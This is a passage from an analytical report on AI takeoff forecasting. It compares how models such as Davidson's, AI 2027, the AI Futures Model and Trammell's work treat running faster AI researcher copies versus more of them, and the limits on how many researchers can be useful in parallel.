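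If the researcher in the 20-hour cycle thought 50 times as slowly, the thinking would take 500 hours instead of 10, and the whole cycle would take 510 hours, about 25 times as long as before. Thinking 50 times as fast would only roughly halve the cycle. It is therefore consistent to believe that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt doubts that this effect is large. The compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and 2025, and labor stayed useful throughout. He finds it hard to believe that compute and labor both matter only within a narrow range and that research happens to be in that range now. But the number of near-frontier runs didn't grow ten-million-fold, so the history is weaker evidence if those runs are the input that matters.

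In his other reply, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people, whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have about as much compute as we have. They could go through the same argument about their own companies, and the step from their NormalCorp to their AutomatedCorp would closely resemble our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They would therefore be wrong to conclude that faster thinking wouldn't help because research was already in balance. We can't tell from general principles whether we are in their position, so Greenblatt thinks we should treat our step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as about equal to our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

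This is a good argument against assuming that today's researchers happen to be at the limit. It is much weaker once we look at how research companies work, and Greenblatt himself makes an exception for such evidence, although he doubts that anyone could gather it reliably without experiments. The aliens would notice that their chips sat idle for months while they thought. Human researchers notice the opposite, and one Forethought interviewee complained of a queue for chips. On the 20-hour cycle, the aliens would spend 98% of their time thinking, while a person would spend half. We would therefore learn more about AutomatedCorp from reliable figures on how researchers divide their time than from the comparison with SlowCorp.

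### Speed or headcount

Greenblatt doesn't divide his 20-fold speedup between faster thinking and extra staff, but his assumptions allow a rough division. With a λ of 0.3, the 50-fold increase in headcount multiplies labor by 3.2 and the 50-fold increase in speed multiplies it by 50, for a total of about 160. If a constant elasticity connects labor to progress, and the improvement in quality has no effect, the 20-fold speedup breaks down into about tenfold from speed and twofold from headcount. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working day and night, which on the same assumptions makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. The rest of the speed contributes only about fivefold.

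But quality probably accounts for a large part of the gain. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. If quality brought a sixfold gain here, speed and headcount would need to supply only the remaining factor of 3.3, with about 2.5 from speed and 1.3 from headcount. They probably contribute more than that, because NormalCorp already employs some of the best researchers and so has less to gain from quality.

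AutomatedCorp's researchers also take chips away from its experiments. Greenblatt supposes that each researcher needs about ten H100s, which comes to 2 million of the 10 million chips in the real company. If the company ran them at half speed and γ is 0.76, as the prices of fast modes imply, each copy would need about three chips. That would free 1.4 million chips, giving the experiments 18% more chips. With equal weights on labor and compute and a σ of 1, research would slow down by about 23%, so running the researchers at full speed is the better use of the chips. With a σ of 0.5, research would speed up by about 17%, because the researchers already spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

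A company could also free those chips for experiments by keeping the speed the same and running about 59,000 copies instead of 200,000. If λ is 0.3, it would keep 69% of its research labor, compared with 50% if it halved the speed. If λ is 0.7, it would keep only 43%, so halving the speed would be better.

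## What takeoff models assume about copies and speed

A fleet with a tenth as many copies, each running ten times as fast, produces as many tokens as the slower fleet. If the exponent λ applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, the faster fleet supplies twice as much research labor when λ is 0.7 and 3.2 times as much when λ is 0.5.

A simple test of a takeoff forecast is whether it changes when many slow copies are replaced by fewer, faster ones that produce the same total number of tokens. Most forecasts don't change. The faster fleet would cost more on real chips, but the test leaves that cost out to show only how a forecaster counts labor.

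### Labor as computing power

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is an ancestor of several later ones. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can fully automate a task only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The size of the AI workforce is therefore

AI workers = operations per second available / operations per second that one worker needs

From the price of renting A100 chips, Davidson calculated that a human brain's worth of computing cost about $10 an hour.

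The research equation has two steps:

dQ/dt = R^λ

S = Q^r

R is research output at a given moment, which combines people, AI workers and experiments. Q is the running total of R, and S is the level of software. Each time Q doubles, S doubles r times. Davidson's default value for λ is 0.7.

AI labor enters R as computing power, so the slow fleet and the fast fleet give the same forecast. Davidson has raised the idea of running fewer, faster copies, but the model has no variable for it. With his original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in about 2040. Newer data on chips and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and λ plays no part in that shift.

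### Copies, speed and multipliers in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, gives copies and speed as separate figures. In March 2027 of the scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model run at 50 times human speed and make algorithmic progress 50 times as fast. Dean's compute forecast has about a million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of the year.

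Dean's 50 times human speed means 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. Cerebras chips already run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. But Dean's figure is based on humans thinking at ten words per second. If a copy needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did to do an hour of human work, 670 tokens per second is only 2.4 to 24 times human speed.

The scenario's takeoff forecast uses a simpler equation than Davidson's:

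calendar time = human-only time / progress multiplier

Human-only time is how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. The multiplier is 5 once AI is a superhuman coder, 25 once it matches the best human researchers, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence in general. Lifland and his co-authors reached these numbers by argument and partly from a survey. They did not calculate them from the number and speed of copies, so there is no λ to adjust, and the multipliers would not automatically change if a tenth as many copies each ran ten times faster.

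Speed became important when a critic applied Amdahl's law to the research speed multipliers. For research to go 25 times as fast, the activities that AI can't speed up must take less than 4% of the original time, and for 250 times, less than 0.4%. The critic doubted that AI would help that much with everything.

Another commenter replied that AI researchers as good as the best people would also be about 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Extra copies don't help with an activity that can't be divided, but a single copy still finishes it 30 times as fast. The commenter added that the scenario's AI systems run at 100 times human speed by the time the multiplier reaches 1,000, so any limit on the multiplier would have to come from a shortage of computing power for experiments.

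This reply depends entirely on speed. If the company instead ran 900 times as many copies at human speed, the activities that can't be divided would take as long as ever, and the critic would be right. Speed also can't account for the whole multiplier, because copies that think 100 times as fast can finish undividable thinking at most 100 times as fast. The other factor of ten has to come from better decisions or shorter chains of steps.

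The critic then argued that speed doesn't help where AI does the work badly, so many fast agents that choose poor experiments may not be worth much. The commenter answered that the milestone requires AI to match the best human researchers, so AI would have to overcome such weaknesses first. The critic thought 1.5 to 10 years of human-only time was unreasonably short for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. At a constant multiplier of 5, those years become 3.6 months to two years. The commenter also thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. Overall, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

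### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced these fixed multipliers with a model that calculates them. The model has separate variables for coding labor, experiments and research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them).

Coding consists of many tasks that only slightly substitute for one another. On each task, labor is the number of people plus the chips assigned to it multiplied by the AI's efficiency. The model combines the tasks into total coding labor, L, and raises it to the power λ, which is 0.5 by default. The developers call the result serial coding labor. Chips for experiments, K, have their own exponent of 0.65, so ten times the chips count as about 4.5 times as much. The two then combine into experiment throughput, X:

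X = ( α (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) (L^0.5)^ρ )^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Here α is the weight on experiment compute. This value of ρ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which makes labor and compute slight complements. Research taste, T, multiplies the result:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is software efficiency, and β is the exponent from Jones's equation.

The model has no separate term for speed, despite the name "serial coding labor". The AI part of L is chips multiplied by efficiency, which combines copies and speed before the square root applies, so the fast fleet and the slow fleet give the same forecast. If the model applied λ only to the number of copies, the fast fleet would have 3.2 times the serial coding labor of the slow fleet. With equal weights on labor and compute, and equal amounts of both after their exponents, throughput would rise 1.7-fold. If labor were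 already 100 times as abundant as compute, it would rise 1.4-fold. In each case, software would improve faster by the same factor as throughput.

One of the developers agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for AI and human labor. They also say that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

The difference between parallel and serial labor also affects how forecasters interpret current evidence. In the model, a company's serial uplift from AI is the square root of its parallel uplift (λ = 0.5). The median parallel uplift for the start of 2026 is 1.8, which is like having 1.8 times as many coders or making the existing ones about 1.3 times as fast. In 2026 the AI Futures Project began using uplift estimates, along with AI companies' revenue, to judge how far AI is from automating coding completely. If researchers report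 that AI makes their coding twice as fast, a forecaster would infer a parallel uplift of 4 with a λ of 0.5, 2.7 with a λ of 0.7, and 5.7 with a λ of 0.4. Forecasters can therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same report about how far AI is from full automation.

METR (2026) also took a square root when it estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, but for another reason. It assumed that AI had multiplied the output of code by 8 and left all other work unchanged. With coding taking half of researchers' time, the formula is

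uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent in METR's formula is coding's share of the time, not a penalty for parallel work, and the result is the speedup of the whole research job. The square root in the AI Futures Model gives only serial coding labor, and a shortage of experiment compute can reduce the gain further. METR's formula also allows researchers to make up for slow steps by producing more code. Under Amdahl's law, which treats the job as fixed, making half of it eight times as fast would speed up the whole job by only 1.8 times.

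Once AI has automated coding, research taste affects the model's forecast more than labor does. Takeoff can accelerate through taste alone if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. With Lifland's original settings, this happened in 38% of simulations, and the median time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was five years. Lifland himself expected about two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected 1.5.

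In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how quickly taste improves, which was previously a guess. They gave AI models and 24 human experts the same research problems, with 40 hours on one H100 chip for experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. They defined taste by the computing time needed to reach a given score, so a model that reaches an expert's score in half the computing time has twice the taste. By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert on each problem, and the leading models' taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

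Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. The chance of a takeoff driven by taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because their problems were small and easy to score and didn't require choosing a research question.

Speed could also affect the forecast through taste. In one test, Opus 5.0 had to keep working during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its taste was 1.38 times as high, though the 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. Writing 200,000 tokens takes about an hour at 54 tokens per second and less than five minutes at 750, so fast copies can think much more during a short experiment. In the AI Futures Model, however, taste depends only on effective compute.

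### The software feedback loop

In the scenario that Eth and Davidson examined for Forethought, software keeps improving on a constant stock of chips. They argue that a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones soon after it automated its research. Better software would then let it run more or better researchers on the same chips. In the version given by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Jones's equation is joined to a second one for the workforce:

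dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

E = kA

Forethought defines the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and treated diminishing returns to parallel labor as a separate parameter.

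Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce by dividing the tokens a company can produce in a day by the tokens an AI model uses to do a researcher's day of work. They estimate that OpenAI could produce about 10^13 tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation uses only total tokens, so a tenth as many copies running ten times as fast gives the same workforce.

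Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. If λ measured only the effect of adding workers, 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce multiplies progress by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. The estimates probably also reflect something else that grew along with the workforce, such as computing power, which Chan and colleagues name as a possible source of bias in r. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 would make many slow copies better than fewer fast ones, even if the fast copies used no more compute for the same work.

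#### Turning smarter researchers into more researchers

Better AI models are both smarter and cheaper to run, but Forethought's takeoff model can represent these gains only as a larger workforce. A reader objected that a superhuman researcher might do things in a month that no number of ordinary researchers could do. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter researchers, and explained how he converts intelligence into a number of researchers.

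Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more productive speeds up progress by 1.5 times, and tripling the number of researchers does the same. The model then treats a gain of one standard deviation as equivalent to tripling the workforce. Davidson assumes each further standard deviation has the same effect. He accepts that this eventually requires an absurd number of parallel researchers, whose real contribution would level off. But if the gains from intelligence don't level off, the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

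This shortcut is reasonable for intelligence. The conversion starts from an observed gain in productivity, so an error in λ mostly cancels when the model turns headcount back into progress. But for speed, the model counts copies that are three times as fast as three times the labor. In Davidson's illustration λ is about 0.37, because 3^0.37 is 1.5, so progress would be 1.5 times as fast. If everything in the research process went three times as fast, progress would triple. To represent that as headcount, Davidson would have to count about 20 times as many researchers.

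The conversion is also uncertain for intelligence. Davidson assumed that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes researchers' progress four times as fast. When he recalculated from AI 2027's survey and an estimate by Greenblatt, he got only 2.2 times. That figure implied a company would gain more from doubling its copies than from doubling training compute to make them smarter, an implication he thought was wrong.

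### Three economic models from 2026

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the feedback loop from AI software to the rest of the economy. Research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. Cunningham and colleagues describe the condition for acceleration using a table in which each entry is the percentage by which one input, such as software or chips, accumulates faster when another grows by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the AI workforce is an amount of computing power for running models, so splitting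 it differently between copies and speed doesn't change the result.

Tadepalli keeps the same growth equation but objects to treating all researchers as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. On an automated task,

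output = human labor + efficiency × chips

A software explosion requires two things. AI has to get cheaper to run fast enough, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. Each condition has its own version of r, which must be above 1. For efficiency,

r = λη/β = growth of efficiency / growth of research input = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

where η links efficiency to the level of technology. The growth rates are annual. The capability version is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Across 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, both conditions held in 49%.

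This model also treats the two fleets as the same, because both produce the same number of tokens per chip. If the fast fleet needed more chip time per token, the model would count it as a less efficient use of chips and show only a loss. Tadepalli treats better work on a task as equivalent to cheaper work, so even in this model a better researcher can replace several worse ones.

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labor as

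effective AI labor = K × C^θ

K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and C is the capability of the model, based on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The paper writes the exponent θ as γ, which this report uses for the price of speed. It estimates θ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth as much as 16% to 35% more computing power for the same model. This again treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more copies, and it doesn't distinguish copies from speed because K includes both.

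They then ask how much one point of capability must raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. Capability rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the log of algorithmic efficiency, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Their rough estimate of the actual gain, based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The return to research already includes λ, so they don't need to estimate λ separately.

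Jaffe and Sherburn added improvements in taste to this calculation as a second feedback loop. Progress in a fully automated company would then be self-sustaining if θ were above about 0.21, which is inside the estimated range. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

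### Results of the test

The last column below shows how much labor the faster fleet would have if λ applied only to the number of copies.

| Model | How AI labor enters | λ or its equivalent | Does the forecast change? | Labor of the fast fleet if speed escapes λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Computing power / computing power per worker | 0.7, Davidson's default | No | 2.0× |
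| AI 2027 | Copies and speed stated separately | None; multipliers come from judgment | Not by any formula, though the reply to the Amdahl criticism depends on speed | Not defined |
| AI Futures Model | Chips × efficiency | 0.5, the developers' default for coding | No | 3.2× (coding labor only) |
| Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden | In proportion to the quality of software | Part of r in the first; a separate parameter in the second | No | Depends on λ |
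| Chan and colleagues | Tokens per day / tokens per researcher-day | 1.40, the average of three estimates | No | 0.4× |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues apply it | Part of the feedback strengths | No | Depends on λ |
| Tadepalli | Chips × efficiency | Cancels out of the conditions | No | Depends on λ |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Computing power × capability^θ | Part of the return to research, which is 1 | No | Depends on λ |

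Of these forecasts, only AI 2027 distinguishes between running copies faster and running more of them, and it has no equation for the difference. The other forecasts don't necessarily predict too slow a takeoff, because a company would have to pay for the extra speed, and at 2026 prices the gain could be small or negative. The models can't be used to check this because they leave out both the benefit of speed and its cost.

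### How far λ moves the forecasts

There are few published results on λ. When Kannegieter and a commenter lowered it to 0.1 in runs of Davidson's 2023 model, full automation came two to five years later. In the AI Futures Model, the length of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and one list of six settings that could stretch takeoff beyond 6.5 years doesn't include λ. Coding labor matters less in that model as the company runs short of experiment compute, so λ has most of its influence before full automation.

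How the models treat labor as a whole has had a larger effect. The model used for AI 2027 gave a median arrival date of 2027 to 2028 for superhuman coders, while the December 2025 model gave about 2032. Most of the difference came from a new treatment of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Predicted timelines have since become much shorter again. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

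For a software explosion, λ has two separate effects. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. In Chan and colleagues' equations, the growth rate of software rises with A^(λ−β). If g is the growth rate at the start, the time until progress is ten times as fast is

time = 0.9 / ( g (λ − β) )

Since β is λ/r, the difference λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), so halving λ doubles the time if r and g are held constant. Chan and colleagues start with a software doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.5, the same calculation gives about 44 months. Two forecasters who agree that an explosion will happen could therefore differ by more than two years on how long it takes for progress to become ten times as fast.

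The estimates of r also come from periods when the research workforce grew mainly by adding people, so they include the λ of human researchers, which may not apply to copies. Tadepalli's central r is 1.07, and a λ about 7% lower for an AI workforce would bring it below 1. Greenblatt assumed that λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as a company's workforce becomes very large. The same fall in λ would lower Tadepalli's r to about 0.46. If Davidson is right that copies divide work better than people do, r would be higher than estimated.

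#### Using efficiency gains for speed

A company doesn't have to use better software to run more copies. It can keep the number of copies the same and run them faster. Doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the chips, so it makes the same copies 2^(1/(1+γ)) times as fast, where γ is the speed-cost exponent. If λ doesn't apply to speed, r becomes

r for speed = 1 / ( (1 + γ) β )

The table starts from Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2 and assumes that copies and people have the same λ.

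| λ | r if gains go into more copies | r if gains go into speed, γ = 0.76 | r if gains go into speed, γ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

At a λ of 0.4, speed is the better use of the gains at either value of γ. At 0.7, the process would fade instead of accelerating if a company used all the gains for speed. Neither value of γ can hold for many doublings of speed, because γ rises steeply as copies approach the hardware's top speed.

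However, a company may gain some speed without giving up total output. If engineers get the same ability from a dense model a quarter of the size, the same chips produce four times as many tokens and, by the square-root rule, each copy's top speed doubles. A company already running copies near top speed could then run twice as many, each twice as fast. With λ at 0.4, its research labor would rise 2.6-fold, compared with 1.7-fold if it only added copies at the old speed. Takeoff models that count only tokens leave out this extra gain from speed.

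## A ceiling on how many researchers can be useful at once

With a constant λ, a company can make research go as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. When λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but still adds something. At a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argued in a July 2026 report and an accompanying paper that this is implausible. He thinks the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and that takeoff models have left this limit out.

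### The robot factory

Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, and they would probably need several rounds of this before the factory became more productive. He says no number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes.

The usual formula implies that enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose 100 engineers take a year to do it. Ten minutes is 1/52,560 of a year, so with a λ of 0.5 the job would take 52,560² times as many engineers, or about 276 billion. With a λ of 0.7, it would take about 550 million. This is implausible for a factory, but models like the one Eth and Davidson use apply the same formula to a workforce that grows by many orders of magnitude. The model in Davidson and Houlden includes a penalty for parallel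 labor, but no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once.

The limit can move. With an accurate simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at the same time, and with better robots they could rebuild the factory sooner. Trammell calls the tools and methods that set how much research effort a field can use at one time its parallelization technology. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Carlini's test with the GCC compiler is another, since it gave 16 agents different bugs to fix when they had all been fixing the same one. In Trammell's model, the scarcer of two things limits research:

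effective research = min( raw research effort, effort that the parallelization technology can use )

He thinks most fields have been short of researchers in the past, so the second quantity rarely mattered. It could matter much more once a company can multiply its researchers by running more copies.

Part of this idea appears earlier in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash program could build human-level AI. It points out that money speeds up research less when people have to solve the sub-problems in order, and that slow feedback limits the speed of a whole project. Trammell adds that the limit rises as tools improve, so a forecaster has to estimate how quickly.

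### Three cases

The usual evidence for a software explosion is that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Trammell accepts half of this reasoning. If software had improved more slowly than research effort, there would be no explosion in his model either. But if it has improved faster, the outcome still depends on the ceiling:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never gets in the way and the conventional forecast holds.
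- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

The simulation below is this reference's own simplified version of the three cases. It adds a ceiling to the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues use, in which the number of AI researchers, E, grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. With P as the ceiling,

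growth rate of software = constant × min(E, P)^λ / A^β

The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months and r is 1.39, as in their calculation, but λ is 0.5, so β is 0.36. The ceiling starts equal to the workforce and doubles φ times each time software doubles. Because ideas get harder to find, effective research has to double 0.72 times per software doubling to keep the pace constant. The ceiling therefore outruns the frontier if φ is above 0.72.

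| How the ceiling moves | φ | Software doublings in three years | Pace of progress after three years | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with research effort | 1 | 13.9 | 3.8× | 44 months |
| Lags research effort, outruns the frontier | 0.85 | 9.6 | 1.5× | 92 months |
| Only sustains ordinary growth | 0.72 | 8 | 1× | Never |
| Lags the frontier | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.6× | Never |

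The last row follows from the same equation, though it is not one of Trammell's cases. If the ceiling rises that slowly, progress slows even though the company has more researchers every month.

Lowering φ from 1 to 0.85 more than doubles the time until progress is ten times as fast. But after one year, progress would be 1.3 times as fast if the ceiling kept up and 1.1 times as fast if φ were 0.85, so someone watching the first year of automated research couldn't easily tell which case the company was in.

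### What faster chips would relieve

Trammell argues that no company could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them with today's technology would take so much space that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. But a company would only want to try the promising ideas, and nobody knows how many of those there are at any one time. Trammell's two other reasons are more important in practice.

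One limit is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the number of steps that must run one after another. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps of half a second each, so it takes about 14 hours. Suppose also that its chips already spend most of their time exchanging results, so adding more chips to the run would barely speed it up. With ten times as many chips, the company could do ten such runs at once, but the first result would still arrive after about 14 hours. If new chips halved the time per step, it would arrive after about seven.

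Coordination also limits how many researchers can be useful at once. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine their work. Faster chips don't increase the number who can do this, because if every copy runs ten times as fast, each one reads its colleagues' notes ten times as fast, but the colleagues also write ten times as many. However, at ten times the speed, a company needs only a tenth as many copies to do the same amount of thinking, so fewer have to coordinate.

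Ord reaches a compatible conclusion about experiments by a different argument. He defines the generation time as the time an AI system takes to produce its successor. In the usual models, any steady acceleration leads to a singularity, a date when the equation gives infinite progress. Ord shows that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly toward zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, improvements could still grow from one model to the next, but there would be no singularity.

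He also shows that progress can accelerate forever without a singularity. If dA/dt = A log A, software grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Trammell's second case could therefore include quite different kinds of explosion, depending on how the ceiling rises.

### A jump that happens once

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies need no education and can share their code and logs. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore raise the ceiling substantially, but a company can make that change only once. After that, the ceiling rises only as fast as coordination methods improve, and improving them is itself a research problem with its own limit on how many researchers can be useful at once.

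In the simulation, if automation raises the ceiling to ten times the size of the workforce and the ceiling then rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, the workforce grows into the extra room for about 33 months. By then progress is 3.2 times as fast, and it stays at that pace. If the ceiling starts at a hundred times the workforce, progress becomes ten times as fast after 44 months, just as it would without a ceiling, and then levels off. In general, a jump in the ceiling by a factor of h multiplies the eventual pace by h^λ.

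A hundredfold jump might therefore be enough to make the ceiling irrelevant. Software would have to double about 24 times, a more than ten-millionfold improvement, before the workforce reached the ceiling, and engineers could well run out of ways to improve the software before then.

A company could also start out above its ceiling. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. If only a million could be useful at once, the other 19 million would add nothing, and the ceiling would limit progress from the first day. The company could assign surplus copies to improving coordination without slowing its other research, but only as many as could be useful on that problem.

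### Using the surplus for speed

The ceiling limits only the number of useful researchers, so a company that has reached it can still use its chips to make them faster. If a company runs a million copies and only 100,000 can be useful, it can shut down 90% of them without losing any research and use the freed chips to speed up the rest. The remaining copies run 3.7 times as fast if γ is 0.76, as the prices of fast modes imply, and 2.6 times as fast if γ is 1.4. Extra copies above the ceiling add nothing, so λ is effectively zero there, and any speedup is worthwhile however many of the spare chips it uses.

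Using gains in software efficiency to run copies faster can also allow an explosion that a ceiling on headcount would otherwise prevent. Suppose the ceiling never rises, so φ is 0, and the company uses every efficiency gain to speed up the same number of copies. If λ doesn't apply to speed, progress becomes ten times as fast after 30 months with a γ of 0.76 and after 105 months with a γ of 1.4.

These results assume that copies can keep getting faster, and the 30-month path requires them to become more than 500 times as fast as at the start. The fastest service that OpenAI sells for GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 14 times the standard speed. If copies could become only 14 times as fast, progress would peak at about 2.6 times its original pace after 21 months, even with a γ of 0.76. It would then slow down because ideas would keep getting harder to find and the company could no longer add useful copies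 or make them faster. Faster hardware, or smaller models of the same ability, would postpone the slowdown.

The calculation also assumes that experiments speed up along with thinking. If they don't, faster copies spend more of their time waiting for training runs. Speed can therefore get around the limit on coordination, at least for a while, but it can't remove the delay from experiments that must run one after another. Trammell discusses faster chips only as a way to shorten experiments. A takeoff model that includes his ceiling but not researchers' speed would probably overstate how restrictive the ceiling is.

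### Objections and other ceilings

Trammell himself lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Copies could become more intelligent, and develop better research taste, much faster than people can. With Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate, acceleration through taste alone became the likely outcome in the AI Futures Model. A ceiling on headcount wouldn't change that, because improving taste doesn't require more researchers. AI models also won't leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that ending such departures would help technology enormously.

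Automated researchers think much more alike today than members of a human team do, though they could eventually think less alike. Trammell says that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But engineers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, so he expects further training to make teams of copies more diverse. That would raise the ceiling, since copies with different ideas duplicate less of each other's work.

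One reader of the paper thought that better memory, continual learning and the direct exchange of internal states between copies would solve most of the coordination problem. The main limit would then be how many experiments have to run one after another. This is a prediction, and companies would still have to make these methods work in very large groups. The same reader pointed out that the argument applies only to technological progress. Robots that build more robots could still keep speeding up economic growth, because a second copy of a factory is as useful as the first.

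Trammell also overstates how unusual a ceiling is. In Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, even unlimited AI labor makes research only about 30 times as fast if labor and compute are slight complements. Tadepalli derives a ceiling from tasks that only people can do. With L human researchers, a share u of tasks that AI can't do, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ (below 1), research capacity can never exceed

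L / u^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5 and people have to do 10% of the tasks, unlimited AI labor is worth at most 100 times the human workforce. At 1%, the limit is 10,000 times. This ceiling disappears when AI can do every task. The ceiling from experiment compute rises with more chips. Trammell's ceiling remains after full automation, and more chips don't raise it unless somebody also finds a way to use them together.

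The ceiling's height depends on what AI research is like, and people disagree sharply about that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, compares AI research to the kind of mathematics AI already excels at, where persistence and wide knowledge solve well-defined problems. Companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and don't much care about the theory, so working through a long list of ideas is more valuable to them than to mathematicians. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If much of AI research consists of separate ideas that nobody has tried yet, a very large number of copies could be useful at once, given enough chips to test the ideas.

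Naam (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He thinks parallel agents help to finish many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. In an earlier essay he found that OpenAI's token use per researcher had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had grown only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, far below any λ in this debate. But this is weak evidence for a ceiling on useful researchers, because chips also limit the number of experiments, and the count doesn't reflect their quality. Naam accepts that better ways of dividing problems among agents could change his conclusion, and this concession brings him close to Trammell's position.

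### The experiment Trammell proposes

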